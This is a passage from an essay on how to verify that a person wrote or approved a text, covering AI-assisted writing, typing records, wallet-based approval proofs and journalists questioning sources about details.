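Requiring proof that a person wrote the text would also exclude many honest people. In a survey of Prolific participants described by Stanford's business school, about a quarter said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, most often because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Alice may be an engineer writing in her third language who asks a model to correct her English. Her account of the tests is no less reliable because of the corrections. A hoaxer who writes every word himself can pass even a perfect test of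 human authorship.

Typing records may be useful when it matters that a person composed the text themselves. For example, an examiner wants to know what a student can write, and a psychologist asking an open question wants the participant's own answer. However, Davalos and Zhang say that a suspicious record should only start a conversation with the student and never be treated as proof of misconduct.

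Vouching takes so little effort that Alice could endorse a thousand machine-written letters without reading them, or let an AI agent endorse them while she sleeps. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research (2025)* separates people who use a model for parts of a task, such as translation or wording, from people who let an agent complete the whole task with little or no oversight. An employment proof looks the same in both cases.

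A wallet could show recipients whether Alice had approved a message herself. Before signing, it could display the letter and require her fingerprint, and the proof could state that the holder had approved this particular message. Messages that an agent sent under a general permission would carry a different statement. Recipients would have to trust the phone to enforce this, and Alice could still approve a letter without reading it, but she would have to be present to approve each one. A service could block her pseudonym for abuse without working out whether she or her agent had chosen the words.

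A journalist can also test whether the source understands the letter. In a January paper, Condrey suggests interrupting writers with questions, such as why they chose a particular example. A chatbot could help Alice answer general questions about valve testing, but it would help much less if the journalist asked which valves failed, on what date and who else was in the room, and then checked the answers with someone else who was there.
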